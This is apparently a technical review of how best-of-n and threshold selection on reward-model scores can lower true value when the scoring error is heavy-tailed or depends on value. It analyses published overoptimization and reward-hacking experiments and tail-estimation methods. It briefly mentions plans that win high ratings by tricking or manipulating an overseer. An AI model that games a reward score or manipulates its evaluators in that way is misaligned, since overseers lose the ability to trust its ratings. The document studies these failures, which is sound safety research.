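A lower value is rarer, which reduces the first term in the exponent, but its error has a thicker tail, so the second term lowers the probability by less. The two effects balance where (1 − v)² = log t, so the most likely value is 1 − √(log t). This falls without limit as t grows, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value does too, at a rate of at least order √(log t). With ε = 0.1, the correlation between score and value over all answers is 0.995, so no ordinary test would reveal this decline.

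However, the most likely value falls extremely slowly. It is about −2.7 at a bar of a million and reaches −10 only at a bar of about 10⁵². The theorem proves that a fixed variance gives no protection in the limit, but the coin-flip examples come closer to a realistic case of disaster.

### The values with the thickest error tail

The same calculation explains all of these constructions. Compare two levels of value, v and w. Among passing answers, the ratio of their densities is

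[f_V(v) / f_V(w)] · [P(X ≥ t − v | V = v) / P(X ≥ t − w | V = w)].

The first bracket stays fixed as the bar rises. If the error has a thicker tail at v than at w, the second bracket grows without limit, so v eventually dominates w, however rare v was at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly conclude from their theorem that selecting for a high enough score picks out the values whose error has the thickest tail.

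A small group of bad answers can therefore suddenly make up most of the high scorers. Suppose that 99% of answers have a standard normal value and an independent standard normal error. The other 1% have a value of −3 and an error with variance 1 that follows the earlier example's power law with tail index 3. The average value of answers scoring above the bar is 2.2 for a bar of 4, 1.9 for 6, −2.0 for 7 and −3.0 for 10. About one answer in 72,000 clears a bar of 6 and one in 400,000 clears a bar of 7, so drawing only a few times as many answers can turn a clear gain into a clear loss.

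If error is heavy-tailed and value is light-tailed, error supplies the excess even when it depends on value. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, give the condition for this, which uses the same slowly growing margin h(t) as the proof of Theorem 5 by Kwa and colleagues. If the chance that value exceeds h(t) is negligible relative to P(X > t), the score has the same tail as the error, however strong the dependence. A normal value and a power-law error meet this condition with a margin of √t. Dependence can still let any value accompany a huge error, instead of the ordinary value expected under independence.

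When value V is exponential with mean 1 and error X is Pareto with tail index 3, the value of a high-scoring answer depends on how the two are paired, even though their separate distributions stay the same. If the best answers receive the largest errors, so that X = e^(V/3), an answer that scores 100 has a value of 13.4, and one that scores 10,000 has a value of 27.6. Value then grows without limit, roughly as three times the logarithm of the score. If value and error are independent, the average value approaches 1 at high scores. If the worst answers receive the largest errors, an answer that scores 100 has a value of about one millionth, practically the lowest possible.

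When value and error are both heavy-tailed, dependence between them can also make them share a high score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that such dependence could arise because more complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate. Suppose each plan has a random scale S with a power-law tail of index 3. Its value is S times a standard normal variable, and its error is S times an independent normal variable with standard deviation 2. Value and error then both have power-law tails. But for any given S they are independent normal variables with variances in the ratio 1 to 4, so value averages a fifth of the score at every score, as it would if S were fixed.

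Selection keeps raising the average value, but individual plans still vary widely. At high scores, value's share of the score has a standard deviation of 0.28, and about 19% of the plans have a negative value. The single-big-jump principle fails here because a large S enlarges both terms at once. Foss and Richards prove that the principle still holds under a shared cause like S if the events that make a huge term likely are rare enough compared with the huge terms. Large values of S are not rare enough, because S has the same tail index as the terms.

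### Whether value plus error is a natural description

Some critics object to the additive model itself. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that people worry about proxies because proxies behave differently in different domains. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert judge may assess ordinary research proposals well but fail completely on one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer does not expect such failures to resemble independent noise. A commenter adds that the error between two arbitrary functions U and V is computed from V, so we have no reason to expect it to be independent of V.

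The additive form by itself assumes nothing, since any score can be written as value plus the difference between the two. For example, if a score U is unrelated to value V, its error is U − V, which has covariance −Var(V) with value. In the formula for correlated normal terms, this is the borderline case c = −a, where selection has no effect on value. If the score is anticorrelated with value, then c < −a and selection lowers value. The objection therefore applies to the assumption that error is independent of value, and it is correct on that point.

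The unrelated score also shows that the tail of the error can be misleading when error depends on value. Selecting on a score unrelated to value is the same as picking at random, even though the error may be extremely heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that if a test score has no long upper tail but value has a long lower tail, the error will have a long upper tail, because a disaster with an ordinary score has a huge positive error. They suggest that optimizing the score could then be very harmful. How harmful it is depends on how often disasters score highly, which the size of their errors does not determine.

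Thomas and Kwa concede in the post that it may be more natural to model value and score as a pair, which would make the error an artificial construction. Kwa defends the additive model in later comments. He argues that the error has a natural meaning when value has components that the score misses, or when the score has components that are only ways to trick the overseer. For example, a plan might earn some of its rating by solving a real problem and some by using sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. He also expects that whatever produces an extreme error, such as a trick that makes a person type a huge number into the rating box, will usually have little effect on value.

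This defence works for missing components if we separate value and error differently. Let value be A + B and the score be A + N, where A, B and N are independent. The error is N − B, which depends on value. But selection acts only on A and N, so every result for independent terms applies with A in place of value and N in place of error, while B stays at its average. Selection then cannot do harm, but it could if A and B traded off against each other, for example because both draw on the same limited budget. Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of trade-off as a reason why extreme optimization of a proxy can lower value, and they also suggest that dependence may explain declines measured with reward models.

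A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is closer to the reviewer's concern. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The score comes from a model of the user that gives their original taste as much weight as 50 past items, but its weight for the real user is only 5 items. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, score and value have a correlation of 0.8. The highest value is 56,539, but the version with the highest score has a value of only 986.

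El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as compelling evidence, and their measure of satisfaction is another reason for caution. A perfect match between content and taste earns 100,000 points in a single round, while a miss by 0.1 earns about 100. The totals therefore depend heavily on a few near-perfect matches, and a small error in the model of the user can change which versions of the algorithm get those matches.

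Kwa originally expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions than independence. One candidate was that the error is light-tailed at every value. The example with error only between −1 and 1 shows that this assumption is not enough when the error is also unbiased. The published paper reports that the intuitively obvious ways to weaken independence lead to false statements. A commenter doubts that finding a weaker condition would help much, because any such condition would need its own argument that real graders satisfy it.

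A high score is not trustworthy merely because error is smaller for good plans. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that very good plans are sometimes easier to evaluate, for example when they come with a formal proof that a computer can check. Plans without a proof may still reach the bar through error. A selector can avoid that problem by rejecting any plan without a checked proof, whatever its score.

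## What the rule predicts for picking outputs by reward score

The automatic grader is usually a reward model, a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. Developers rarely have numerical ratings to train it on. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. People say which of two answers they prefer, and training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher.

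The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model writes n independent answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Here, the distributions of value and error are over all the answers the language model might write to that question.

### The runner-up sets the bar

In best-of-n, the winner scores below a given level only if all n answers do. The chance that the winner is in the top 1% of possible answers is therefore 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for n = 100. The chance that it is in the top 2% is 87% for the same n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the density of w, the fraction of possible answers that the winner beats, as n·w^(n−1). This density never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before.

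Best-of-n is exactly selection above a bar that varies from one batch to the next. The bar is the runner-up's score. Knowing that score tells us only that the winner scored higher, so the winner is a random draw from all possible answers above it. The earlier results about bars therefore apply. In particular, if value and error are independent, the best of n is at least as good on average as a random answer, for any n.

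On average, a fraction 2/(n + 1) of possible answers score above the runner-up among the n samples, so best-of-n is slightly less strict than keeping the top 1/n. But the two behave alike as n grows.

### Three errors with the same variance

Suppose value is standard normal and three reward models have errors with variance 1 but different distributions: normal, Laplace (exponential tails on both sides), and the power law with tail index 3 from the earlier example. Each model's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with value over the whole population of answers.

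With normal error, the score has a standard deviation of √2. The top 1 in 1,000 scores average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 4.76. On average, half of that score, 2.38, is true value. The top 1 in 1,000,000 scores average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 7.0 and an average true value of 3.5.

The Laplace density is proportional to e^(−λ|x|) and has variance 2/λ², so a variance of 1 requires λ = √2. The average value cannot exceed λ · Var(V), which is 1.41. The threshold for the top 1 in 1,000 is a score of 5.1, and the average value there is already within 0.001 of this limit.

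When the error follows a power law, the average value of outputs scoring above t is the density of the score at t divided by the probability of scoring above t. The top 1 in 1,000 outputs score above 6.2, where the density is 0.00053, so their average value is 0.00053/0.001 = 0.53. The top 1 in 1,000,000 score above 60, where the approximation 3/t gives an average value of 0.05.

| Answers kept | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
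|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.50 | 1.41 | 0.05 |

With normal error, average value grows roughly like √(log n), so each further improvement takes many more samples. With power-law error, it eventually falls like n^(−1/3), a tenfold drop for every thousandfold increase in n. Best-of-n itself gives averages of about 2.29, 1.41 and 0.66 at n = 1,000. The power-law average is higher than the table's 0.53 because the runner-up's score, which the winner must beat, is usually a little lower than the threshold used there, and a lower threshold gives a higher average value when error is power-law.

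At n = 10 the three reward models are almost equally good, with the one with power-law error slightly ahead. A standard accuracy test counts how often the better of two random answers gets the higher score. The model with normal error ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the one with Laplace error 77%, and the one with power-law error 79%. At n = 1,000 this order is reversed, so the accuracy test is even more misleading than the comparison at n = 10.

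Sriraman and Block would object to the averages in the table, because giving an answer a numerical value is somewhat artificial if people only ever compare answers. They prefer the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random one. In the order of the table, the win rates are 97%, 84% and 64% for the top 1 in 1,000, and 99.8%, 84% and 51% for the top 1 in 1,000,000. The three outcomes therefore do not depend on the units we use to measure value.

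Slow growth in the winning score does not prevent value from returning to its ordinary level. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if reward tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, the average winning reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards, but their bound concerns only the score. An error with tail e^(−√x) satisfies their condition with θ = ½. If value is standard normal, the winning score then grows like (log n)², while the average value of outputs scoring above the matching bar falls like 1/(2 log n), to about 0.07 at n = 1,000 and 0.04 at a million.

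### Which values of n are large enough

People draw far fewer than a million answers to an ordinary question. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tests values of n up to 1,024, which is already a lot of computation for one reply. Whether a limit matters in this range depends on the tail index and on where the tail begins.

In the power-law example, average value peaks at about 1.34 when n is roughly 40, and half of that gain is gone by n = 1,000. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, the decline begins much later, when n reaches about four million (2²²).

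Gui and colleagues simulated budgets up to n = 512 with a uniformly distributed value and errors from Student's t distribution. With tail indices from 2.5 to 6, value rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation tested. With an index of 10 the results were mixed, and with an index of 30 value was still rising at n = 512. Error with an index of 30 is formally heavy-tailed, so value must eventually return to its ordinary level. But for an index a the return proceeds like n^(−1/a), and 512^(−1/30) is still 0.81, so for practical purposes this error behaves like normally distributed error.

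El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping only the top-scoring answers can be counterproductive if the fraction kept is below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value over all answers. This minimum is about half of the answers when ρ is 0.9, and 14% when ρ is 0.99. The rule concerns the correlation among the answers kept, not their average value, and it is far too cautious as general advice. For the three reward models above, with ρ = 0.71, the formula gives 100%, which would rule out any selection, yet keeping the top tenth raises average value by at least 1.2 in every case.

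A heavy tail can also begin so far out that batches of moderate size n rarely reach it. Suppose that value and error are both standard normal, except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the reward model, which gives that answer an error of at least 10 drawn from a power law with index 3. Only 1% of batches of 100 answers contain a faulty score, so the highest-scoring answer has an average value of 1.76, compared with 1.77 without the fault. At n = 10,000, a faulty score is the highest in 63% of batches, and the average value is about 1.1 instead of 2.7. At n = 100,000, it is about 0.2 instead of 3.1.

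No realistic experiment at n = 100 could detect the difference between 1.76 and 1.77. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded value. If two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their best-of-n averages differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of value. For δ = 1/10,000 and n = 100, this limit is about 1% of the range. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers drawn.

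Within that number, the curve is easier to interpret, because Gui and colleagues also prove that the average value of the best of n has no more turning points as n grows than average value has as the score's rank rises. So if average value rises with rank up to some point and then falls, best-of-n has at most one peak, and a user can increase n until an extra answer stops helping without missing a higher peak further on. This requires enough labelled answers to distinguish a real decline from noise.

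Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a more direct check. All wrong answers have the same value, so any differences between their scores come from error. Gui and colleagues propose plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above each level. The plot approaches a straight line if the error is exponential, keeps getting steeper if it is normal, and flattens out if it is heavy-tailed. The check assumes that errors are distributed the same way for right and wrong answers, and it cannot detect a tail that begins beyond the last observed score.

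### Rescaling the score

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the exact probability that an output wins as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F and G depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, taking logarithms of positive scores or applying any other strictly increasing function leaves the winner unchanged.

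Such a function can still change the tail of the error completely. In the power-law example, replacing each score U with tanh(U), which rises with U but stays between −1 and 1, changes the error to tanh(U) − V. The size of this new error is at most 1 + |V|, so it is light-tailed. But the same answers still score highest, and their average value still returns to zero as n grows. This does not contradict the theorem on light-tailed errors, which requires the error to be independent of value. Among answers with new scores close to 1, the new error is about 1 − V, so it falls by one point for each extra point of value.

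A light tail in the score is therefore no evidence that best-of-n is safe, since rescaling the scores can produce a light tail without changing which answer best-of-n picks. The method of Hsu and colleagues estimates the tail of the scores for each question and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. They call a tail heavy, however, when many answers lie close to the maximum of a bounded score. Rescaling can change this estimate and therefore the method's choice, even though the best-of-n choice stays the same.

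Clipping replaces every score above a level c with c. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties. If the selector breaks ties at random and n is large, the winner is a random draw from all answers that score at least c, so best-of-n becomes selection above a fixed threshold. In the power-law example, clipping at 2.4 keeps average value near its peak of 1.40 however large n becomes. With normal error, average value would keep growing without clipping, but the same clipping stops it at about 1.49. Clipping therefore helps only if whoever chooses c already knows roughly where higher scores stop indicating better answers.

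Rounding creates unintended ties. In the experiments in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the computer stored rewards in a 16-bit format, and on average only 6% to 40% of the rewards for a question were distinct, depending on the set-up. The paper shows that such ties can only lower the winner's expected rank. Ties therefore reduce value when higher-ranked answers are better, but they can protect value when higher-ranked answers are not better, as the clipping example shows.

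The invariance holds only for the final score. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 1, 1 and 30, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher average, 10.7 against 3. If we clip each model's score at 5 before averaging, the first answer's average drops to 2.3 and the second answer wins. Clipping before averaging can keep one model's huge error from changing the ranking, but clipping the average afterwards cannot put the better answer first.

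The size of the final score does matter for training that maximises average reward under a KL penalty, which limits how far a model moves from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues raised rewards to a high power while keeping their order. When they used these rewards in this kind of training, quality ratings from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

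## What has been measured on reward models

Suppose that value is standard normal and error follows the power law with tail index 3. Swapping the two distributions leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no amount of data on scores alone could distinguish the two reward models. But answers that score 10 have an average value of 0.42 before the swap and 9.6 after it.

A second, trusted judgement of the highest-scoring answers can distinguish normal error from power-law error of the same variance. Among the top 1 in 1,000 answers, average value was 2.38 with normal error and 0.53 with power-law error. Values within each group have a standard deviation of 1 or less, so 100 trusted judgements determine the average to within about 0.1. Finding those 100 answers is harder, because it requires scoring 100,000 outputs.

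The second judgement can be noisy, as long as its errors average zero and are unrelated to the reward model's. If the same trick inflates both scores, the second will repeat the first one's error. The two scores also need a common scale before subtraction. If an extra point of value adds two points to the reward on average, the raw difference depends on value even when the noise does not.

The tail of the score still tells us about the tail of the error if value and error are independent. Suppose that at least half of all answers have a value of zero or more. Then at least half of the errors above t produce scores above t, so a heavy-tailed error makes the score heavy-tailed, and a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error. Without independence, a light-tailed score can be the sum of two heavy-tailed terms that cancel. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it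 unusual.

### Estimating a tail from a sample

The Hill estimator uses only the k highest scores. Write u₁ for the highest score, u₂ for the next, and so on. The estimate is the average logarithm of their ratios to the next score down:

H = (1/k) · [log(u₁/u_(k+1)) + … + log(u_k/u_(k+1))].

If the tail function is proportional to x^(−a), the logarithm of such a ratio is exponentially distributed with mean 1/a. H therefore estimates 1/a, with a standard error of about H/√k. An estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a tail index of a = 5.

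H is positive for light tails too. In a large sample from a standard normal distribution, it is about 0.29 for the top 10%, 0.21 for the top 5%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. Analysts therefore plot H for many values of k. As the threshold rises, H levels off at a positive value if the tail follows a power law, but keeps falling towards zero if the tail is light.

H also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, and reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change how any two answers compare, but it lowers H on the top 1% of the normal sample from 0.13 to 0.04.

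A Q-Q plot compares the sample with a chosen distribution by plotting the highest score against the expected highest of the same number of draws from that distribution, the second highest against the expected second highest, and so on. If the distribution fits, the points lie close to a straight line. If the chosen distribution is exponential, the right-hand end of the plot bends upwards for a heavy tail and downwards for a tail lighter than exponential. The last point is unreliable, because the maximum of an exponential sample has a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the distribution's mean, however large the sample is.

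In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) instead fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Adding a constant to every score does not change the estimate of ξ, which has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold.

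Zhou uses this to work out how many scores it takes to compare two samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ, each sample needs about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 in total if the threshold keeps the top 5%. Testing one sample against an exponential tail takes about half as many. The same approximation gives:

| True tail index | ξ | Scores needed above the threshold | Outputs needed, keeping the top 5% |
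|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 220 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 830 | 17,000 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 7,200 | 144,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that the tail has reached its limiting shape at the threshold. An error with a tail index of 30 is hard to detect, but it also behaves much like a normal one at the values of n people use. A tail that begins beyond the sample is more worrying. If one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the reward model, a sample of 16,000 has a 20% chance of containing no faulty scores.

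Zhou's data are toxicity ratings of text from four language models, not rewards, but they show how a small sample can make a tail look heavier than it is. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Every pilot sample passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but only 100 ratings lay above the threshold, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.25. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

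The other false alarm came from the scale of the scores. The toxicity classifier returns a probability, and on the top 5% of these probabilities ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the estimates on the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0. Zhou attributes the high estimates to the fact that probabilities can't exceed 1, but that limit should lower ξ. It does explain an estimate near −1 that one model gave at a higher threshold. The high estimates more likely arise because most of the probabilities are tiny. A tiny probability is nearly the exponential of its log-odds, and taking exponentials turns an exponential tail into a power law.

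### The tails of two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

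Starling's scores for the generated texts looked close to normal. The Hill estimate did not stabilize, and the exponential Q-Q plot bent downwards. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the exponential Q-Q plot contained an outlier, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 at the higher thresholds.

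A Hill estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a tail index near 5, but the top 5% of a standard normal sample gives almost the same estimate, and a different zero point would change it. In the paper's main text, the Hill estimates for this sample are described as consistent with a light tail. That description is fair, but the estimates are weak evidence either way.

The result for generated text matters more for best-of-n, which chooses among generated texts rather than random tokens. It makes a heavy tail with an index of 5 or less unlikely within the range of the sample, though 16,000 texts are barely enough to detect an index of 10. The same holds for the error if it is independent of value, but Kwa and colleagues could not check that assumption because they had no trusted second score for these texts.

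They also searched for token sequences that Starling rewards highly. They calculated that a model using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain 0.02571 in average reward, but multiplying the factors they print gives about 0.019.

### An experiment in which the true score is known

To avoid paying for human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true values. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with each small model and recorded the gold score of the answer it selected. In the notation used here, the small model's score is U and the gold score is V.

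To compare values of n, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of answers from where it started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average gold score of the winner, relative to no selection, followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

where α and β are fitted separately for each reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new scores well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the decline.

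If value and error were independent and normal, the winner's score and value would both grow roughly like √(log n), as d does. The gold score would then be nearly linear in d, and the β term would be zero. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret α as the result of ordinary regression to the mean and look for another cause of β.

Their appendix proves the identity behind this reading. For independent normal terms, the identity gives value the fraction Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of the excess. If value is normal and the error has any other shape but always lies between −δ and δ for some small δ, the same formula holds up to a remainder that becomes negligible relative to Var(X) as δ shrinks. When δ is small, the density of value changes little over the range of possible errors, so f_V(u − x) is approximately f_V(u) − x·f_V′(u). With both means at zero, this gives an average error of u · Var(X)/Var(V),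 which agrees with the identity when Var(X) is small.

The bounded case does not cover extreme scores at a fixed δ. If the value has variance 1 and the error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula attributes a thirteenth of the score to error. Above a score of 6.5, that amount exceeds 0.5, the largest possible error. Average value still grows without limit in this range, and faster than the formula predicts.

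Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the correct answer, "A sponge", wins with a reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, an answer about a tornado wins with a reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, a description of a pothole wins with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, so the gold model also makes errors. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a larger one, so mistakes they share with it do not count as error.

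### What could cause the decline

Error that is independent of true value cannot produce such a decline if its density is log-concave, as the normal density is. By Efron's theorem, expected value then never falls as the score rises, and a larger n only raises the winner's score. The error must therefore depend on true value, have a density that is not log-concave, or both.

The error could be independent but heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open models they measured did not, or that a better search may find heavy tails in the open models too. An independent, light-tailed error could also cause a temporary decline if its density has a second peak, as when a bug adds 10 points to one answer in a hundred.

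Both papers suggest that error and value are dependent. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could hold for ordinary answers but fail for very long ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that produce large errors may also make answers worse.

Comparing best-of-n winners with randomly picked answers can partly settle whether error is independent of true value. If it is, the winners are on average at least as good as a random pick, so if they are worse on average, error must depend on value.

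Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a net loss only beyond twice the d of the peak, where the fitted curve returns to its starting level. If the peak is at n = 100, the curve reaches that level at about n = 5 million, well outside the tested range. The curve's good fit is therefore weak evidence about what happens at such large n.

### Best-of-n experiments since 2025

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used questions with checkable answers, so their true scores did not depend on another reward model. They drew about 20,000 answers per question and resampled from this pool to simulate best-of-n. With n = 8,192 and the language model Phi-3-Mini, accuracy changed by the following percentages relative to no selection:

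| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Selection with the smallest reward model was clearly harmful on GSM8K. Independent error could not have caused this, because the guarantee holds for each question and therefore for the average over questions. A larger share of wrong answers than of right ones must therefore get the very highest scores from this reward model.

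OASST is an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, probably the same one whose scores looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. They tested it only on random tokens, so its tail on maths answers could be different. Even so, the two results together favour dependence over heavy tails as the explanation for this model. For the other three reward models, selection still helped at n = 8,192. The table does not show whether a smaller n would have helped more, and a gain could occur with either independent or dependent error.

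Huang and colleagues' theory allows any dependence between error and value and makes no assumption about tails. It describes a reward model by the root mean square of its error over all answers, here called r. For best-of-n, a general inequality they use limits the winner's average error to

r · n/√(2n − 1),

which is about r·√(n/2). At n = 8,192 the factor is 64. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, an r of only 0.016 then allows an average error of 1, at which point the limit gives no protection. Errors that are small on average can therefore be ruinous when they fall on exactly the answers that selection prefers.

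With larger reward models, some decline appears at smaller n too. Hsu and colleagues ran similar tests on three other language models, using the reward models OASST, Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ARMO-RM. They report that accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n grew to 1,024. They also computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, and these varied widely between prompts. But a large estimate in their sense means only that many rewards lie close to the maximum, so the estimates do not measure the tail of the error. Each estimate also uses only the top 32 answers, so its standard error is about 18%.

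*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the gold-model design with open models. Its reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the average gold score rose with n and then fell, as in the 2022 results.

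They also ran a synthetic test in which the reward equals the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher reward means a lower true score. Best-of-n performance then declines as expected, but only because they built this dependence into the test. The test shows how much damage a fault in the top 5% of scores can do, but not that real reward models have such a fault.

Their Theorem 1 states that, for any bounded true score, the average true score of the best of n answers either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the true score is 1 for answers whose reward ranks between the median and the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The winner's average true score then rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 at n = 450, and rises again to nearly 1 at n = 100,000. The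 theorem needs the condition from Gui and colleagues' result on turning points, that the average true score turns at most once as reward rank rises.

Khalaf and colleagues also convert rewards to ranks before their analysis, which removes all information about the tail.

A brief search in October 2026 found no published measurement of the error's tail for a reward model released in 2025 or 2026. Huang and colleagues examine the tails of their reward models in an appendix, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence for dependence is therefore better than the evidence about tails. None of the reward models in these experiments has more than about 8 billion parameters, so both kinds of evidence come from models much smaller than the strongest current systems.

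The tail of the error has not been measured, but it could be with existing data. The data of Khalaf and colleagues contain about ten million answers with both a reward and a gold score. Once both are on a common scale, subtracting the gold score from the reward gives each answer's error. The top 5% of errors for a single prompt would give 630 values, enough to distinguish a tail index of 8 from an exponential tail. Comparing the errors of good and bad answers to the same prompt would also directly test whether error is independent of true value.
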